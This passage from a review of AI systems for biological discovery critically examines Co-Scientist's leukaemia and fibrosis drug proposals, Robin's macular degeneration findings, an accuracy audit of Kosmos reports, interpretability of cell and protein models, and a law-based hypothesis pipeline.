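Co-Scientist also proposed existing compounds as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia. In one run, its instructions excluded any drug with earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. Experts chose three of the suggestions for testing, and one, KIRA6, killed leukaemia cells. KIRA6 blocks the protein IRE1α, which other researchers had already studied in this leukaemia, so only the choice of compound was new.

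The drug halved the viability of KG-1a, the most sensitive leukaemia line, at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for a non-leukaemic control line. But two of the other three leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so at many doses the drug would harm the control cells more than those two leukaemia lines. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that blocking IRE1α works best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells.

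The experiment measured only whether cells survived, so it can't show that KIRA6 killed them by blocking IRE1α. Mahameed and colleagues had reported in 2019 that KIRA6 also inhibits KIT, a growth receptor on many leukaemia cells. Researchers could settle the question as they did for MELK, by deleting the gene for the drug's supposed target, here IRE1α, and seeing whether the drug still kills the cells.

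For liver fibrosis, Co-Scientist proposed three proteins as drug targets, all of which alter how cells package or mark their DNA. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small liver-like tissues grown from human cells. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat a cancer. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis, so the tests were stronger evidence that the system can choose sensible candidates than that it can find new mechanisms.

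#### Clearing debris in the retina

Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, combines agents that search the literature with one that analyses data. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. After reviewing 151 papers, Robin proposed treating the disease by helping the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the light-sensitive ones, to engulf debris, and then suggested 30 drugs. The researchers tested the top five and found that Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase, made the cells engulf more.

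Robin had found a paper that already reported this effect in cells from human donors. Others had suggested Rho kinase inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on engulfing. In the next round, Robin suggested ripasudil, a Rho kinase inhibitor that doctors in Japan use for glaucoma.

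Ripasudil worked better than Y-27632. Compared with no drug, it increased engulfing 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis and 1.75-fold in a human analysis. Both analyses agree on the direction, but Robin's figure would badly mislead anyone building a model with rates. The researchers also used fluorescent beads instead of the natural debris, because the beads were available. Ghareeb (2026), announcing the *Nature* version of *Robin*, reports further validation in primary human retinal pigment cells.

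Robin also suggested measuring gene activity in treated cells. Expression of *ABCA1*, whose protein pumps lipids out of cells, rose about threefold. Ghareeb and colleagues present *ABCA1* as a possible new drug target, and their abstract links the rise to ripasudil, though the cells in this experiment received Y-27632. The rise is a real finding, but the explanation of its role is still a how-possibly account. It could help the cells deal with what they engulf, result from the engulfing, or be an unrelated effect of the drug. Removing *ABCA1* and repeating the treatment would help distinguish these possibilities.

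According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's makers don't regard the result as a bold leap like AlphaGo's surprising 37th move in a game of Go. They also accept that the treatment needs further validation.

#### An audit of Kosmos

These cases are weak evidence of the average quality of such systems' output, because their makers chose to publish successes. An audit of Kosmos, a system from the FutureHouse offshoot Edison Scientific, is better evidence. Given a dataset and a goal, Kosmos spends up to 12 hours alternating between data analysis and reading, then writes a report that links each statement to code or a paper. In 2025 Mitchener and colleagues had scientists check 102 statements from three of its reports.

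| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines findings | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The overall figure overstates how accurate Kosmos is about mechanisms, because joining separate findings into a mechanism is interpretation. For example, Kosmos found that certain neurons in ageing mice have lower activity in the genes for flippases, enzymes that keep a particular lipid on the inner side of the cell membrane. It then proposed that the lipid appears on the outer side and prompts immune cells to engulf the neurons. Researchers can check the gene activity finding by rerunning the analysis, but they need an intervention to test the proposed mechanism. The audit included only 19 interpretations, so the true accuracy of Kosmos's interpretations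 could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths.

### Reading mechanisms out of predictive models

Another approach is to train a model to predict biological data and then look inside it for the mechanism. If this worked, it might reveal mechanisms that nobody has written about, because such models learn from more data than any person could study.

#### Models of cells

Geneformer and scGPT learned from the gene activity of tens of millions of single cells, largely by predicting hidden values from the rest. Any reliable correlation helps with this task. In *E. coli*, for example, *lacA* activity predicts *lacZ* activity very well because the two genes share an RNA, but removing the protein that *lacA* encodes would hardly affect *lacZ*. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites a study of the two models' attention patterns, which show how strongly a model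 connects one gene with another. The patterns reflected which genes are active together, not which genes regulate others.

A model that has learned gene regulation should predict well what happens when someone switches a gene on or off. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven deep-learning models, five of them large pretrained models of cells, on experiments that activated two genes at once. For comparison, they added up the effects of activating each gene alone. If activating one gene raises the activity of a third by 1.0 on a logarithmic scale, and activating the other raises it by 0.5, this method predicts a rise of 1.5. None of the models did better than this method, even though it can't predict any interaction between the two genes.

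Later that year Miller and colleagues replied that the usual error measures are poorly calibrated. Most genes barely respond to a given change, so a method can get a low error by predicting the average response every time. They found that some deep-learning models did beat such uninformative baselines on measures that give more weight to real differences. Their criticism of the scoring is fair, but a model that beats an uninformative baseline could still have learned little about how genes regulate each other.

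Accurate prediction doesn't show that a model has learned a mechanism either. Posner and colleagues describe a study by Vafa and colleagues in which models learned to predict the paths of planets accurately without learning Newton's mechanics. Posner and colleagues conclude that looking inside a trained model explains the model rather than the world, and that developers need to encourage models to learn mechanisms during training.

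#### Models of proteins and DNA

The results are better for protein language models, which learn by predicting amino acids in protein sequences. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, developed a method called ProtoMech and applied it to the smallest version of ESM2, which has six layers and about eight million parameters. ProtoMech replaces part of each layer with a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. The output of a layer is rebuilt as

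*y*ₗ ≈ *W*₁ₗ*a*₁ + *W*₂ₗ*a*₂ + … + *W*ₗₗ*a*ₗ + *b*ₗ,

where *a*₁ to *a*ₗ are the active features in that layer and all the earlier ones, and the *W*s and *b*ₗ are learned numbers. Researchers can then follow how features in one layer affect those in the next.

| Task | Original model | All features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a protein's family (F1 score) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
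| Predicting the effect of mutations (rank correlation) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The selected features number about 150 to 170 on average, less than 1% of the total, so a reader could go through them. Some match known biology. One responds to HRD, a sequence of three amino acids in the active site of protein kinases, and others respond to the site where kinases bind ATP. In GB1, a small protein, a mutation that improved function activated an extra feature linked to stability, and a harmful mutation shut down most of the circuit.

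The replacement is only partial. ESM2 also has attention, which carries information from one position in the protein to another, and Tsui and colleagues took its output from the original model. When they rebuilt attention from the features as well, performance dropped substantially. The readable circuit therefore leaves out how distant parts of a protein influence each other in the model, which matters because folding can bring those parts together. Tsui and colleagues also used the circuits to design mutants and got better results than with other methods, but they used a neural network to estimate how well the mutants would work and did not make the proteins.

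A more basic limit is that these circuits help to explain how the model recognises a protein, not how the protein works. A feature that detects HRD marks a protein as a kinase, but doesn't explain how a kinase attaches phosphate to another protein. Tsui and colleagues also interpret features by comparing them with known motifs. AMIR Lab's *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope* acknowledges that current knowledge limits what the group can interpret, so a feature for an unknown mechanism could go unrecognised.

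Researchers are extending the method to other models. *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* applies it to one that generates new proteins. The developers of the DNA model Evo 2 and the company Goodfire found a feature that responds to phage DNA in bacterial genomes, and also to the short pieces of phage DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. This suggests that the model has learned something about where the DNA came from, beyond its position in the genome. But a biologist still has to form a hypothesis about what the DNA does and test it in a cell.

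### Starting from laws instead

All these systems look for parts and causes. *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Hempel's older covering-law model to generate hypotheses. Given a research paper, a language model first identifies the phenomenon to explain and describes the process that produces it. It then picks general properties involved in the process, finds laws that relate them, and ranks the laws. Finally, it writes an argument that the phenomenon follows from the best laws and some particular conditions.

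Hempel's conditions admit some bad explanations. To exclude them, Lin and colleagues allow only properties that belong to the causal process, an idea they take from Salmon. Their biological example is photosynthesis, which they explain by the light-dependent reactions and the Calvin cycle. They call these "law-governed mechanisms", and the mechanisms provide most of the explanation.

They tested the method on three well-known papers about neural networks. Four language models produced 60 ideas with the method and 12 without it, and four language models and three human experts scored them all. Both groups of judges gave the ideas based on laws a significantly higher average score, but the difference in medians was significant only for the human judges. The "laws" included Zipf's law of word frequencies and the chain rule of calculus, but also the attention mechanism, which engineers invented.

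The test included no biology, so it can't show whether the method would help a biologist. The lac operon suggests where the method would have difficulty. We can use the laws of chemistry to calculate how much repressor will be on the operator at a given concentration and binding strength, but not to infer that the cell has a repressor.
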